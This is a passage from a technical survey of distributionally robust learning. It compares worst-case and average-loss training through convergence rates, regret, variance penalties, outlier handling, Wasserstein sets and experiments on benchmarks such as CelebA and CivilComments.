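Such tails can also slow the rate itself. Suppose again that the probability of a loss above s falls as s^(-4), and take k = 3/2. The largest of n losses is then of order n^(1/4), so its cube is of order n^(3/4) and adds a term of order n^(-1/4) to the average cubed loss. The estimated worst-case risk therefore converges at n^(-1/4) even though the distribution is fixed, while the average loss still converges at n^(-1/2).

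When a perfect classifier exists, the slow rate arises for a different reason. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct label is 1 above 1/2, and the learner places its threshold at the smallest sampled input with label 1. Its error rate averages about 1/n. For k = 3/2 and ρ = 1, its worst-case risk therefore averages about 0.74 n^(-1/3). The data distribution stays fixed, but the learned classifier's error rate shrinks with n and so stays in the range where q(p) is steep. Bousquet and colleagues note that, for threshold classifiers, every learner has some fixed distribution on which its error falls no faster than 1/n.

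If even the best classifier in the class has an error rate p* above zero, the excess worst-case risk is again at most a constant times the excess average risk, so it falls at least as fast. The constant is q′(p*), because q is concave. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) studies how fast ERM's excess average risk falls on fixed distributions without assuming a perfect classifier. Any such rate also holds for ERM's excess worst-case risk, up to the same constant.

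### Planning a sample and analysing one

The uniform rate is useful when someone must guarantee an accuracy before seeing data, for example when deciding how many scans to collect or setting one procedure for many hospitals. The distribution is then unknown, so the guarantee has to cover rare losses of any frequency.

The pointwise theory is useful for someone who already has a large sample from one problem and wants to measure the uncertainty in the result. Duchi and Namkoong show that the same sample can be used to estimate the variance in their theorem consistently, and so to construct confidence regions for θ*.

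Such regions can be misleading when the sample is too small for the limit to apply. Kasy lists confidence sets that cover the truth too rarely as one consequence of non-uniform approximations. For the two-valued loss with p = 0.000001, k = 3/2 and ρ = 1, the usual 95% interval for the worst-case risk contains the true value in about 94% of samples of 10 million cases, but in only about 61% of samples of one million. Most of the failures at one million cases come from the 37% of samples that contain no large loss, for which the interval is the single point 0.

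## Can average-loss training reach the same worst-case guarantee?

The lower bounds apply to every learner, so slow rates alone are no reason to prefer robust training to ERM. The choice between them depends on which model each selects from the same data. With zero-one loss, both select the same classifier. With other losses, ERM can select a model whose worst-case risk stays too high at any sample size, because some models have small losses on most cases and very large losses on a few.

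### Zero-one loss

Suppose classifier A has error rate p_A and worst-case risk q_A, and classifier B has a higher error rate p_B. The worst reweighting for A has only two density ratios, a = q_A/p_A on the cases A gets wrong and b = (1 − q_A)/(1 − p_A) on the cases it gets right.

The same two ratios work against B. Give a to a set of B's errors with total probability p_A, and b to every other case. Both ratios occur with the same probabilities as before, so the divergence has not changed and the new distribution lies in the uncertainty set. (If B's errors do not divide in this way, give all of them the average of the ratios. By convexity, this cannot raise the divergence.) B's error rate under the new distribution is

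a·p_A + b·(p_B − p_A) = q_A + (1 − q_A)(p_B − p_A)/(1 − p_A),

which is above q_A unless q_A is already 1. Worst-case risk therefore rises with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 1, and then stays there.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this ordering for every f-divergence, both for the data distribution and for the sample. A classifier with the fewest errors on the sample therefore also has the lowest worst-case error on it, whatever the divergence and radius. Likewise, choosing a penalty strength by worst-case zero-one risk on validation data gives the same answer as choosing it by ordinary validation error, provided the worst-case risk is below 1.

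### What ERM's rates become

Let p* be the lowest error rate in the class. ERM's error rate exceeds p* by at most about √(p*·d/n) + d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Reweighting amplifies this gap as before.

If p* is well above d/n but small compared with ρ, the excess worst-case risk is at most of order

ρ^(1/k) p*^(1/2 − 1/k) √(d/n),

which is the usual n^(-1/2) rate. If p* is zero, the worst-case risk is of order ρ^(1/k)(d/n)^(1/k*).

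With k = 3/2, ρ = 1 and d/n = 1/10,000, and ignoring logarithms and the constants in the error bound, the excess worst-case risk is about 0.009 when p* is 0.1 and about 0.040 when p* is zero. A hundred times as much data reduces these to about 0.0009 and 0.0083. Convergence is slower when a perfect classifier exists (p* = 0), but the total worst-case risk is still far lower. At the original sample size it is about 0.040, compared with about 0.61 when p* is 0.1. Robust training would give the same numbers because it selects the same classifier.

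### An inequality for bounded losses

For other losses between 0 and M, a low average risk still limits the worst-case risk. Setting η = 0 in the dual formula bounds the worst-case risk by c_k(ρ) times the k*-norm of the loss. Because the loss is at most M, its k*-th power is at most M^(k* − 1) times the loss itself. Averaging and taking the k*-th root gives

worst-case risk ≤ c_k(ρ) M^(1/k) (average risk)^(1 − 1/k),

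which Zhou and Liu state together with the simpler fact that the worst-case risk is never below the average risk.

ERM therefore meets a worst-case target ε once its average risk is at most M(ε/(c_k(ρ)M))^(k*). With M = 1, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, this threshold is about 1 in 800 at k = 2 and 1 in 15,000 at k = 3/2. If some model in the class has zero loss, ERM's average risk can fall as 1/n, and its worst-case risk then falls as n^(-1/k*). For zero-one loss, no learner can guarantee a faster rate.

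The inequality is much less useful when every model has a substantial average loss. Program B in the earlier example causes nine hours of extra work for one patient in ten and none for the rest. At k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the inequality bounds B's worst-case risk by 4.0 hours, close to the true 3.6. But ERM still selects B over program A, whose worst-case risk is 1 hour.

Zhou and Liu also use the inequality to bound the robust learner's average risk. This risk is at most the learner's worst-case risk, which is at most the worst-case risk of the best average-risk model plus sampling error. So if some model has almost no average loss, the robust learner also has a low average risk, and the choice between the two learners matters less.

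### When both learners have the same target

The f-divergence worst-case risk depends only on the distribution of a model's loss, and it cannot fall when the probability of exceeding each loss level rises or stays the same. A model with the lowest probability of exceeding every level therefore minimises both the average risk and every f-divergence worst-case risk. Under zero-one loss, any two classifiers can be ranked this way, because the error rate determines the loss distribution.

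Duchi and Namkoong give two cases with squared error where the robust and ordinary optima coincide. In the first, a linear model is correct and the noise at each input has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, though the noise may be larger at some inputs than at others. In the second, the inputs and the outcome are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. In both cases the robust estimate may be less efficient than ordinary least squares, so robustness can require more samples without changing the target.

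### Subgroups that one model cannot fit

The average-loss and worst-case targets differ when a model has to trade one part of the population against another. Suppose an outcome y equals a slope times x plus normal noise, with x standard normal. The slope is 0 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, but the model must use a single slope θ. The risk in each group is the squared distance between θ and the group's slope, plus the noise variance. ERM converges to the average slope, 0.1, and more data does not change that limit.

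Duchi and Namkoong prove that as α goes to zero in mixtures of this kind, the CVaR solution, which does not require group labels, approaches the slope that minimises the larger of the two group risks. With noise variance 1 in both groups, that slope is 0.5 and the larger risk is 1.25, against 1.81 for ERM.

The next table shows that unequal noise changes the robust slope. Its last two columns use regret, which is a model's risk in a group minus the lowest risk any slope attains in that group.

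| Noise variance (majority, minority) | Robust slope | Largest group risk, ERM | Largest group risk, robust | Largest regret, ERM | Largest regret, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.81 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2.81 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

When the minority is noisier, ERM's worst-group risk is 0.81 above the lowest attainable. The robust learner removes this excess by fitting the minority exactly and ignoring the majority. When the majority is noisier, the robust learner fits the majority exactly, and the minority's risk is higher than under ERM. In both cases the robust learner fits only the noisier group, whose high risk comes partly from noise that no model can remove.

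### Minimax regret

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the largest regret over the uncertainty set. In the slope example, this gives θ = 0.5 at every noise level, with a regret of 0.25 in each group. But when the noise is unequal, the worst-group risk is 2.25, compared with 2.00 for DRO.

Their example predicts a coin toss under squared loss, where the probability of heads μ can be anything from 1/2 to 1. Predicting z has risk z² − 2μz + μ and regret (z − μ)². DRO predicts 1/2, because that is the best prediction for the fair coin, which is the noisiest. Its regret is therefore 1/4 on a coin that always lands heads. Minimax regret predicts 3/4, and its largest regret is 1/16.

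Minimax regret can also choose badly. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models with the following risks under two distributions.

| Model | Risk under Q1 | Risk under Q2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 | slightly above 0.5 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, although model 3 is far better under Q2 and hardly worse under Q1. This happens because regret under Q1 is measured against model 1, which performs far better there than any model with acceptable performance under Q2. DRO selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

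Their bounds assume that no density ratio exceeds B and cover a finite list of distributions. The table omits B, as well as the complexity of the model class and the logarithm of the list's length. R* is the lowest worst-case regret of any model in the class.

| Learner | Risk that the bound controls | Sampling error, bounded Lipschitz loss | Sampling error, squared loss and a convex class |
|---|---|---|---|
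| ERM | average risk | n^(-1/2) | 1/n |
| DRO | worst-case risk | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/2) |
| Minimax regret | worst-case regret | n^(-1/2) | √(R*/n) + 1/n |

The fast rate for minimax regret depends on R*. If one model is nearly optimal under every distribution, R* is close to zero and the error falls as 1/n. Otherwise the √(R*/n) term remains, and the 1/n rate holds only for the excess over a constant multiple of R*.

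For DRO, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the n^(-1/2) rate can be unavoidable even with squared loss, a convex class, two distributions and density ratios of at most 2. The slope example suggests why. When the two groups have equal noise, the robust learner has to balance their risks, so an error of order n^(-1/2) in the estimated noise levels moves its slope by a similar amount. The largest group risk has a kink at the balance point, so the excess risk is also of order n^(-1/2). The limit theorem that gave a 1/n excess assumes there is no such kink. Regret subtracts the loss of the best model on the same cases, which cancels most of the noise.

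ERM can match minimax regret when the class contains the true regression function and only the distribution of the inputs changes. With squared loss, its regret under a shifted distribution is then the average squared distance to the true function, reweighted by at most B. This is at most B times its excess average risk, and it falls as 1/n. If the class does not contain the true function, the regret may not fall to zero, as in the example with the slope of 0.1.

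Agarwal and Zhang show that DRO has a weaker bound than minimax regret when the same model is best under every distribution but the noise differs. DRO's bound guarantees only that its risk under each distribution is no higher than the best model's risk under the noisiest distribution, plus sampling error.

A user may care about the error on one unknown target distribution instead of the worst case over a set. For Wasserstein sets, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) bounds this error for both ERM and robust learning. ERM's bound includes a term for the distance between the source and the target. In the robust bound, this term shrinks as the set's radius grows and reaches zero once the set contains the target, but a term for the extra conservatism grows. More data reduces only the separate sampling term, at the rate n^(-1/2).

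### Surrogate losses

Zero-one loss is hard to optimise, so practitioners train classifiers on a surrogate such as the logistic or hinge loss. Average-loss and worst-case training can then pick different classifiers, because a surrogate loss can take more than two values.

Hu and colleagues show that, with a surrogate loss, any stationary point of the plug-in robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The robust objective's gradient is an average of the cases' gradients, weighted by the worst-case density ratios, which never decrease as the loss increases. The steeper loss's derivative is the original loss's derivative multiplied by the ratio. The exponential loss, for example, is steeper than the logistic loss. A steeper loss gives outliers more influence, and it is still a surrogate for ordinary classification error. If the class contains every measurable function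 and the true distribution is known, some robust solution makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

Hu and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with linear classifiers, cross-entropy loss and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5, over 50 random splits. The robust classifiers had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points. The gap was largest on a satellite-image dataset, where ERM had 25.2% error and robust training 30.8%. The ordering theorem implies that robust training's worst-case error on that dataset is also higher, at about 79% against 73% for ERM. Robust training did have the lowest worst-case risk when they measured the surrogate loss rather than classification error.

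Their remedy allows reweighting only of whole categories, such as the classes, instead of single cases. The ordering theorem no longer holds, because two classifiers with equal error rates can make their errors in different categories. On the Adult income dataset, the remedy reduced the error under the worst reweighting of the classes from 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

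### Tail and average performance in experiments

Much of the experimental evidence for robust training comes from accuracy on a subgroup, which the ordering theorem does not cover. Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on 60,000 images, most of them handwritten, and replaced between 0 and 10% with typed digits. Both learners fitted linear classifiers to the same neural network features, without information about which images were typed. The table gives the test error on typed digits, with chi-square DRO at a radius of 50.

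| Typed share of training data | ERM, all typed digits | Robust, all typed digits | ERM, typed 9s | Robust, typed 9s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

On handwritten digits, every model had an error below 1%, and robust training raised it by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Putting all probability on a subgroup with share α takes a chi-square divergence of (1/α − 1)/2, so a radius of 50 covers any subgroup that makes up at least about 1% of the data. Results were less consistent for smaller subgroups. With no typed digits in training, the robust model's error on typed 6s was 38.4%, against 35.6% for ERM.

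Another experiment used an absolute loss to predict violent crime rates for 2,118 communities, with 50 random splits into 1,800 training and 318 test cases. As the radius of the uncertainty set grew, the median error rose slowly and the largest error fell. Several forms of regularised ERM did not reduce the largest errors in this way.

In a third experiment, models classified photographs of 120 dog breeds, and a prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the five highest scores. On each model's hardest breed, accuracy was 17% for the robust model and 3% for ERM. Overall accuracy was 38% for the robust model and 28% for ERM. Because overall accuracy also improved, Duchi and Namkoong suspect that part of the gain came from regularisation, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about robustness itself.

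### Outliers

A learner that gives more weight to high losses also gives more weight to mistakes in the data. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the model predicts the correct labels, so the mislabelled cases all have a zero-one loss of 1. These cases have a weight of 1% in the average, but up to 10% in CVaR with α = 0.1 and up to 11% in a chi-square set of radius 0.5.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found this effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending with 5,049 training cases. They trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO. The robust models had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training even though the training loss fell steadily. Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 cases in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under ERM. Robust training became stable and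 accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, it deteriorated again, while ERM changed only slightly. Removing high-loss cases may also have removed hard but correctly labelled ones, so the label flipping is the cleaner test.

Contaminated training data also limits how accurate worst-case learning can be. Suppose a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary distribution, and the loss has a bounded moment of order 2j. The best attainable excess risk on the clean data is then of order ε^(1 − 1/(2j)) for CVaR and ε^(1/2 − 1/(2j)) for chi-square. More data does not reduce this error if ε stays the same. As j grows, the exponents approach 1 and 1/2, which are the values of 1/k* for the two sets. Amplifying rare losses makes them hard to estimate and also makes a small share of bad data harmful.

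Their method, DORO, drops a fraction of the highest losses in each batch before it computes the robust risk. The next table gives test accuracies for recognising blond hair in photographs of faces (CelebA) and recognising toxic online comments (CivilComments). Each dataset has 16 overlapping groups.

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
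|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| Chi-square DRO | 83.9% | 67.8% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO with DORO | 82.2% | 68.3% | 90.1% | 67.2% |

Plain robust training clearly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered average accuracy by more than 11 points. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy differed from ERM's by less than the margin of error, and its average accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower. The standard deviation of average accuracy across training epochs on CelebA was 0.7 points for ERM, 11.5 for CVaR and 4.0 for CVaR with DORO.

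For all these results, Zhai and colleagues chose the best model and settings using validation data with group labels, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without such labels. The best values of α were also much larger than the smallest group's share of CelebA, about 0.8%. At α = 0.008, the zero-one CVaR is 1 for any classifier that errs on more than 0.8% of cases, so it is the same for every classifier in the table.

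### Experiments from 2026

Recent work suggests that ERM's disadvantage depends heavily on the model class. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on CivilComments with fixed word features, so the model could not adapt its representation to each group. ERM had an average accuracy of 89.1% but only 2.2% in the worst of 16 groups. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy to 23.0% and chi-square DRO raised it to 24.7%, with average accuracies of 83.5% and 79.8% respectively. Training on the worst of the known groups reached 45.6% in the worst group. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model, ERM reached 64.6% in the worst group. A richer model therefore appears to have helped far more than the robust loss did, although the comparison is approximate because the two papers define their groups differently.

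In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained linear models on house prices in eastern California and tested them in the west. The robust loss, CVaR, made little difference. Its mean absolute error was slightly higher than ERM's ($130,000 against $127,000), and its average error over the worst 2% of cases was slightly lower ($272,000 against $277,000).

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studied models that are pretrained on many tables and predict labels for new rows from a set of labelled rows. The method estimates groups by clustering the training cases within each class and minimises the loss of the worst estimated group. Across five benchmarks, adjusting 0.016% of the parameters with average-loss training (ERM) gave an average worst-group accuracy of 47.3%, and adjusting the same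 parameters with the robust loss gave 72.6%. Like the category reweighting of Hu and colleagues, the method reweights whole groups, not the individual cases with the highest losses.

On income prediction from census data, the robust version raised worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan. But it lowered it to 70.9% in Massachusetts, where the unadapted model already reached 77.0%.

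## Can a shrinking set of alternative distributions speed learning up?

Like ERM, a robust learner whose radius shrinks as ρ/n ends up minimising average risk. It is much faster than ERM in some problems where the best model has nearly the same loss on every case, but slower by a constant factor in most smooth problems.

### The variance penalty

Let z_1, …, z_n be a model's losses on the sample, with mean m and variance s². A reweighting gives case i the probability 1/n + u_i, where the u_i add up to 0. For f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, its divergence from the sample is (n/2) Σ u_i², so a radius of ρ/n requires

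Σ u_i² ≤ 2ρ/n².

The reweighted loss is m + Σ u_i (z_i − m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √(2ρ)/n times √(n s²), which gives

worst-case empirical risk ≤ m + √(2ρs²/n).

The two sides are equal if every u_i is proportional to z_i − m. Case i then has

1 + √(2ρ/n) (z_i − m)/s

times its original weight. Weights cannot be negative, so the formula is exact when

n ≥ 2ρ (m − z_min)²/s²,

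where z_min is the smallest loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give this derivation. They also show that when the condition fails, the worst case is lower than the formula by at most 2Mρ/n, where M is the range of the losses.

In the earlier example with 90 misread scans out of 900 and ρ = 2, each misread scan gets 1.2 times its original weight and each correct one 0.978 times, so the worst-case error is 12%. The formula is exact here, as it is whenever the program reads at least four of the 900 scans correctly.

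A learner could also add the penalty √(2ρs²/n) to the average loss directly, but the result is hard to minimise because the standard deviation is usually not convex in the parameters. For the loss |θ − x|, with x equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, the standard deviation has more than one local minimum. The worst-case risk, however, is a maximum of weighted averages of losses, so it is convex whenever the loss is.

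### What the penalty guarantees

ERM makes mistakes when a poor model happens to do well on the sample, which is more likely if the model's loss varies a lot from case to case. The penalty counts against such models. For linear models with d parameters and losses between 0 and M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that if ρ is a large enough multiple of d log n, then with high probability

risk of the robust model ≤ min over θ of { R(θ) + 2√(2ρ Var(θ)/n) } + 11Mρ/n,

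where R(θ) is the average risk of model θ and Var(θ) is the variance of its loss.

The proof first shows that, for all models at once, the true risk exceeds the worst-case empirical risk by at most order Mρ/n. The robust learner picks the model with the lowest worst-case empirical risk, so that risk is no higher than the worst-case empirical risk of any other model θ. For θ, the worst-case empirical risk is at most R(θ) plus a penalty of √(2ρ Var(θ)/n) and a term for sampling error.

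If the best model's loss has no variance, the upper bound on the robust method's excess risk is of order (d log n)/n. The usual bound for ERM instead has a term of order √(M R(θ*)/n), where θ* is the best model. If θ*'s loss is always 0.5, this term is of order n^(-1/2). But comparing two upper bounds does not prove that ERM is slower, so Duchi and Namkoong constructed a problem in which it is.

### A problem where ERM is slower

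The task is to estimate the median of a number x that is 0 with probability δ and otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. The estimate θ must lie between −1 and 1, and its loss is |θ − x| − |x|. The average risk is δ|θ|. The best estimate is 0, which has zero loss for every value of x.

ERM returns the sample median. When n = 10,000 and δ = 1/√n = 0.01, the sample contains 4,950 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. In about 16% of samples, more than half the cases are ones and ERM returns 1. It returns −1 equally often, so its excess risk is 0.01 in about 31% of samples.

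For θ between 0 and 1, the loss is −θ on the ones and θ on all other cases, so the average loss and the penalty are both proportional to θ. The robust learner moves from 0 to 1 only if the average loss falls faster than the penalty rises. With ρ = 2, this takes more than 5,100 ones, three standard deviations above the mean. Counting both directions, the robust learner errs in about 0.27% of samples.

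The next table keeps δ = 1/√n as n grows. Its last column shows 45 log n/n, the bound on excess risk that Duchi and Namkoong guarantee with probability at least 1 − 4/n when ρ = 3 log n.

| n | ERM, average excess | Robust with ρ = 2, average excess | Guarantee with ρ = 3 log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0031 | 0.000027 | 0.041 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00032 | 0.0000027 | 0.00062 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000032 | 0.00000027 | 0.0000083 |

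With ρ fixed at 2, the robust learner's excess is more than 100 times smaller than ERM's, but it still falls as n^(-1/2). A faster rate requires ρ to grow with log n, so that the probability of an error also goes to zero. The guarantee is very loose. At n = 10,000 and ρ = 3 log n, the learner errs only if the number of ones is at least 8.4 standard deviations from its mean, yet the guarantee drops below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000.

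The hard distribution again changes with n. If δ stays at 0.01, ERM errs in only about 0.16% of samples at n = 100,000, and this share falls exponentially as n grows.

An ordinary penalty on θ² or |θ| would also help here, because it pulls the estimate towards 0. But if someone added 5 to every data point, it would pull the estimate towards the wrong value, whereas the variance penalty would work as before.

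### A problem where ERM is better

The variance penalty favours a model with constant loss even when that model is not the best. Duchi and Namkoong describe a second median problem, in which x is 1 with probability (1 + δ)/2 and −1 otherwise, and the loss is |θ − x|. The best estimate is 1. The estimate 0 always has a loss of 1, so its loss has no variance, but its excess risk is δ. The estimate −1 has an excess risk of 2δ.

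ERM picks 1 or −1, whichever is more common in the sample, while the robust learner stays at 0 unless the majority is clear. At n = 10,000, δ = 0.02 and ρ = 2, ERM picks the wrong side in 2.3% of samples, and its average excess is 0.0009. The robust learner almost never picks the wrong side, which would give the largest excess, 2δ. But it stays at 0 in half of all samples, so its average excess is 0.010, about 11 times ERM's. For this problem, its average excess is higher than ERM's at every positive δ.

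### Radii from confidence intervals

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, choose ρ using empirical likelihood, Art Owen's method of forming a confidence interval for a mean from the means of all reweightings close to the sample. They extend the method to any f-divergence that is smooth at 1, and from a mean to the lowest average risk in a class of models. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of this risk over the set of reweightings. The exact large-sample coverage mentioned earlier holds if the best model is unique.

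For 95% coverage, their ρ is 3.84, the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. This corresponds to ρ = 1.92 here, because their f has twice the curvature of the one used here. For 90 misread scans out of 900, the interval runs from 8.0% to 12.0%, the same as the usual normal interval. A 95% upper limit alone needs only ρ = 1.35 and is 11.6%. The method needs no separate estimate of the variance, and the interval never extends below zero when losses cannot be negative.

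The uncertainty set does not have to contain the true distribution for this to work. If scans vary continuously, no reweighting of 900 scans equals the true distribution. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* warns that a radius chosen so that the set contains the true distribution usually shrinks more slowly than 1/n, which makes the risk estimates far higher than sampling noise justifies. It recommends such a radius only when the model will face conditions substantially different from those in the data.

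The confidence-interval rule keeps ρ constant, but the learning guarantee needs ρ of order d log n because it has to hold for all models at once. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, d log n is about 92, which makes the penalty 13.6 standard errors, compared with about 2 under the confidence-interval rule. A reliable upper limit on the risk also does not make the chosen model better, as Lam (2021) points out in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*.

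### Smooth problems

Let σ(θ) be the standard deviation of the loss and H the Hessian of the average risk at the best model θ*. If the loss is bounded and smooth in the parameters, θ* is unique, and σ(θ*) > 0, then *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the large-sample error of the robust learner's parameters.

| Radius | Error in the parameters | Excess average risk |
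|---|---|---|
| shrinks faster than 1/n | same as ERM | same as ERM |
| ρ/n | ERM's error plus a shift of −√(2ρ/n) H⁻¹∇σ(θ*) | order 1/n, with a constant that is usually larger |
| shrinks more slowly than 1/n | the shift dominates | order of the radius |

The shift moves the parameters towards models with less variable losses. It is zero if σ does not change near θ*, as in linear regression with a correct model and normal noise.

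As an example with a shift, suppose we predict a waiting time with a single number. Waiting times are exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the loss is half the squared error. ERM predicts the sample mean, and its average excess risk is 0.5/n. Long waits cause the largest losses, so the robust learner predicts a value about √(ρ/n) higher, and its average excess risk is 0.5(1 + ρ)/n. At ρ = 2, it needs three times as much data as ERM to reach the same average excess risk. At ρ = 3 log n, the choice that gives the fast rate in the first median problem, its average excess risk is about 29 times ERM's when n is 10,000.

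These results hold only if f is smooth at 1. For total variation, whose f has a kink there, a radius of 1/n has no effect on the limit, and the robust adjustment matters only once the radius is of order n^(-1/2).

Lam proves a more general result. Take any method with a tuning parameter λ that gives ERM at λ = 0 and whose solution, for small λ, is

θ̂ ≈ θ* + (ERM's error) + λK

for some fixed vector K. This covers ridge regression, many Bayesian methods and, with λ equal to the square root of the radius, DRO with smooth f-divergences. ERM's error is about Y/√n, where Y is normal with mean zero. If λ is a/√n, a Taylor expansion gives

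n × excess risk ≈ ½ YᵀHY + ½ a² KᵀHK + a KᵀHY.

ERM has only the first term. The second term is positive. The third averages to zero at any given value of the first, because Y and −Y are equally likely, so it only adds variability. ERM therefore has lower average excess risk, and a lower average of any increasing convex function of the excess. If λ shrinks faster or more slowly than n^(-1/2), the outcome matches the first or last row of the table. No choice of λ improves on ERM to first order.

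Ridge regression can still reduce the average error in large samples, but Lam shows that this gain is of order 1/n². The penalty changes the excess in any one sample by a larger amount, of order n^(-3/2).

### When a speed-up is possible

The first median problem violates Lam's conditions because its average risk, δ|θ|, has a kink at the best estimate. ERM's excess risk on this problem can be of order n^(-1/2) instead of 1/n, which leaves room for improvement. Lam lists such problems as an exception, along with small samples and high-dimensional problems in which few parameters matter.

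Robust learning can converge faster than ERM even when the loss is smooth. Duchi and Namkoong simulated a quadratic loss with 50 parameters and added a noise term that vanishes at the best model. This loss is smooth, but its standard deviation is proportional to the distance from the best model, so the penalty has a kink there. The shift formula also fails, because ∇σ does not exist at that point. At a noise level of 1, the average excess with 100 cases was 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for the robust learner. With 1,000 cases, it was 0.0042 for ERM and 6 × 10^(-18) for the robust learner. Duchi and Namkoong note that the problem is favourable to their method.

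They also bound the possible harm in the opposite case. If the loss is convex and Lipschitz and the average risk grows at least quadratically with distance from a single best model, the robust learner's excess risk is of order (d log(n/d) + ρ)/n. This matches the standard guarantee for ERM as long as ρ is at most of order d log(n/d).

### Sets centred on a fitted model

All these methods centre the set on the sample. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, centre it on a parametric distribution fitted to the sample, such as a normal distribution with the sample's mean. Their argument starts from

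excess risk ≤ (true risk of the learned model − its worst-case risk) + (worst-case risk of the best model − its true risk).

If the set contains the true distribution, the first bracket cannot be positive, however rich the class of models is. The second bracket involves only the best model, so the bound does not depend on the complexity of the class. A set centred on the sample can give the same kind of bound, but when the data have many dimensions, the radius it needs usually shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

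A fitted distribution is closer to the truth if the parametric family is a good one. Its distance is at most about e + √(C/n), where e is the error of the best distribution in the family and C measures the family's complexity. With a Wasserstein set of that radius, the excess risk is at most

2L*(e + √(C/n)),

up to a logarithmic factor in the failure probability, where L* is how fast the best model's loss can change with the data. Minimising the average loss under the fitted distribution, without a set, gives the same bound with L* replaced by the largest such value in the class.

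Suppose L* is 1, the largest value is 10, e is 0.02 and C is 25. With 10,000 cases, the bounds are 0.14 with the set and 1.4 without it. With unlimited data they are 0.04 and 0.4, because more data do not remove the error e. ERM's own bound goes to zero, so the fitted model can help only at limited sample sizes. These numbers are guarantees, but Iyengar and colleagues also report better results than existing methods in experiments on portfolio choice and regression.

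The method needs less data but more computation. The learner usually has to approximate the fitted distribution with simulated cases. One of the method's guarantees, which assumes e is close to zero, requires the number of simulated cases to be proportional to n³ and to the complexity of the class. For a sample of 1,000, n³ is a billion.

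## When does the cost grow with the dimension of the data?

With an f-divergence set, the worst-case loss depends only on the distribution of a model's losses, so the dimension of the data matters only if it makes the class of models richer, as with ERM. Dimension can matter more directly when the uncertainty set depends on where the cases lie. Wasserstein sets allow cases to move to other values, and the first guarantees for them weakened very quickly as the dimension grew, though later work removed most of that penalty. No method can avoid a penalty from dimension when only the inputs may change and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed.

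### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

The type-p Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other. It is the p-th root of the smallest possible average of the p-th power of the distance moved. At p = 1, it is the smallest possible average distance moved.

*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives an example of what such a set guards against. The data are uniform between 0 and 1, although values up to 2 are possible. Model A has a loss of 1 everywhere. Model B has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 20, from 1 upwards. ERM always picks B because no observed value reaches 1, and reweighting the data does not change that. Moving the top 10% of cases up to 1 shifts them by 0.05 on average, or 0.005 averaged over all cases. With p = 1 and a radius of 0.005, B's worst-case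 risk is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 1 for A, so a robust learner with enough data picks A.

### The radius needed to contain the true distribution

The first guarantees for Wasserstein sets required a radius large enough for the set around the sample to contain the true distribution P. The worst-case risk over the set is then at least as high as the true average risk, for every model at once. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019), the necessary radius at p = 1 shrinks only as n^(-1/m) when the data have dimension m > 2 and very large values are rare enough.

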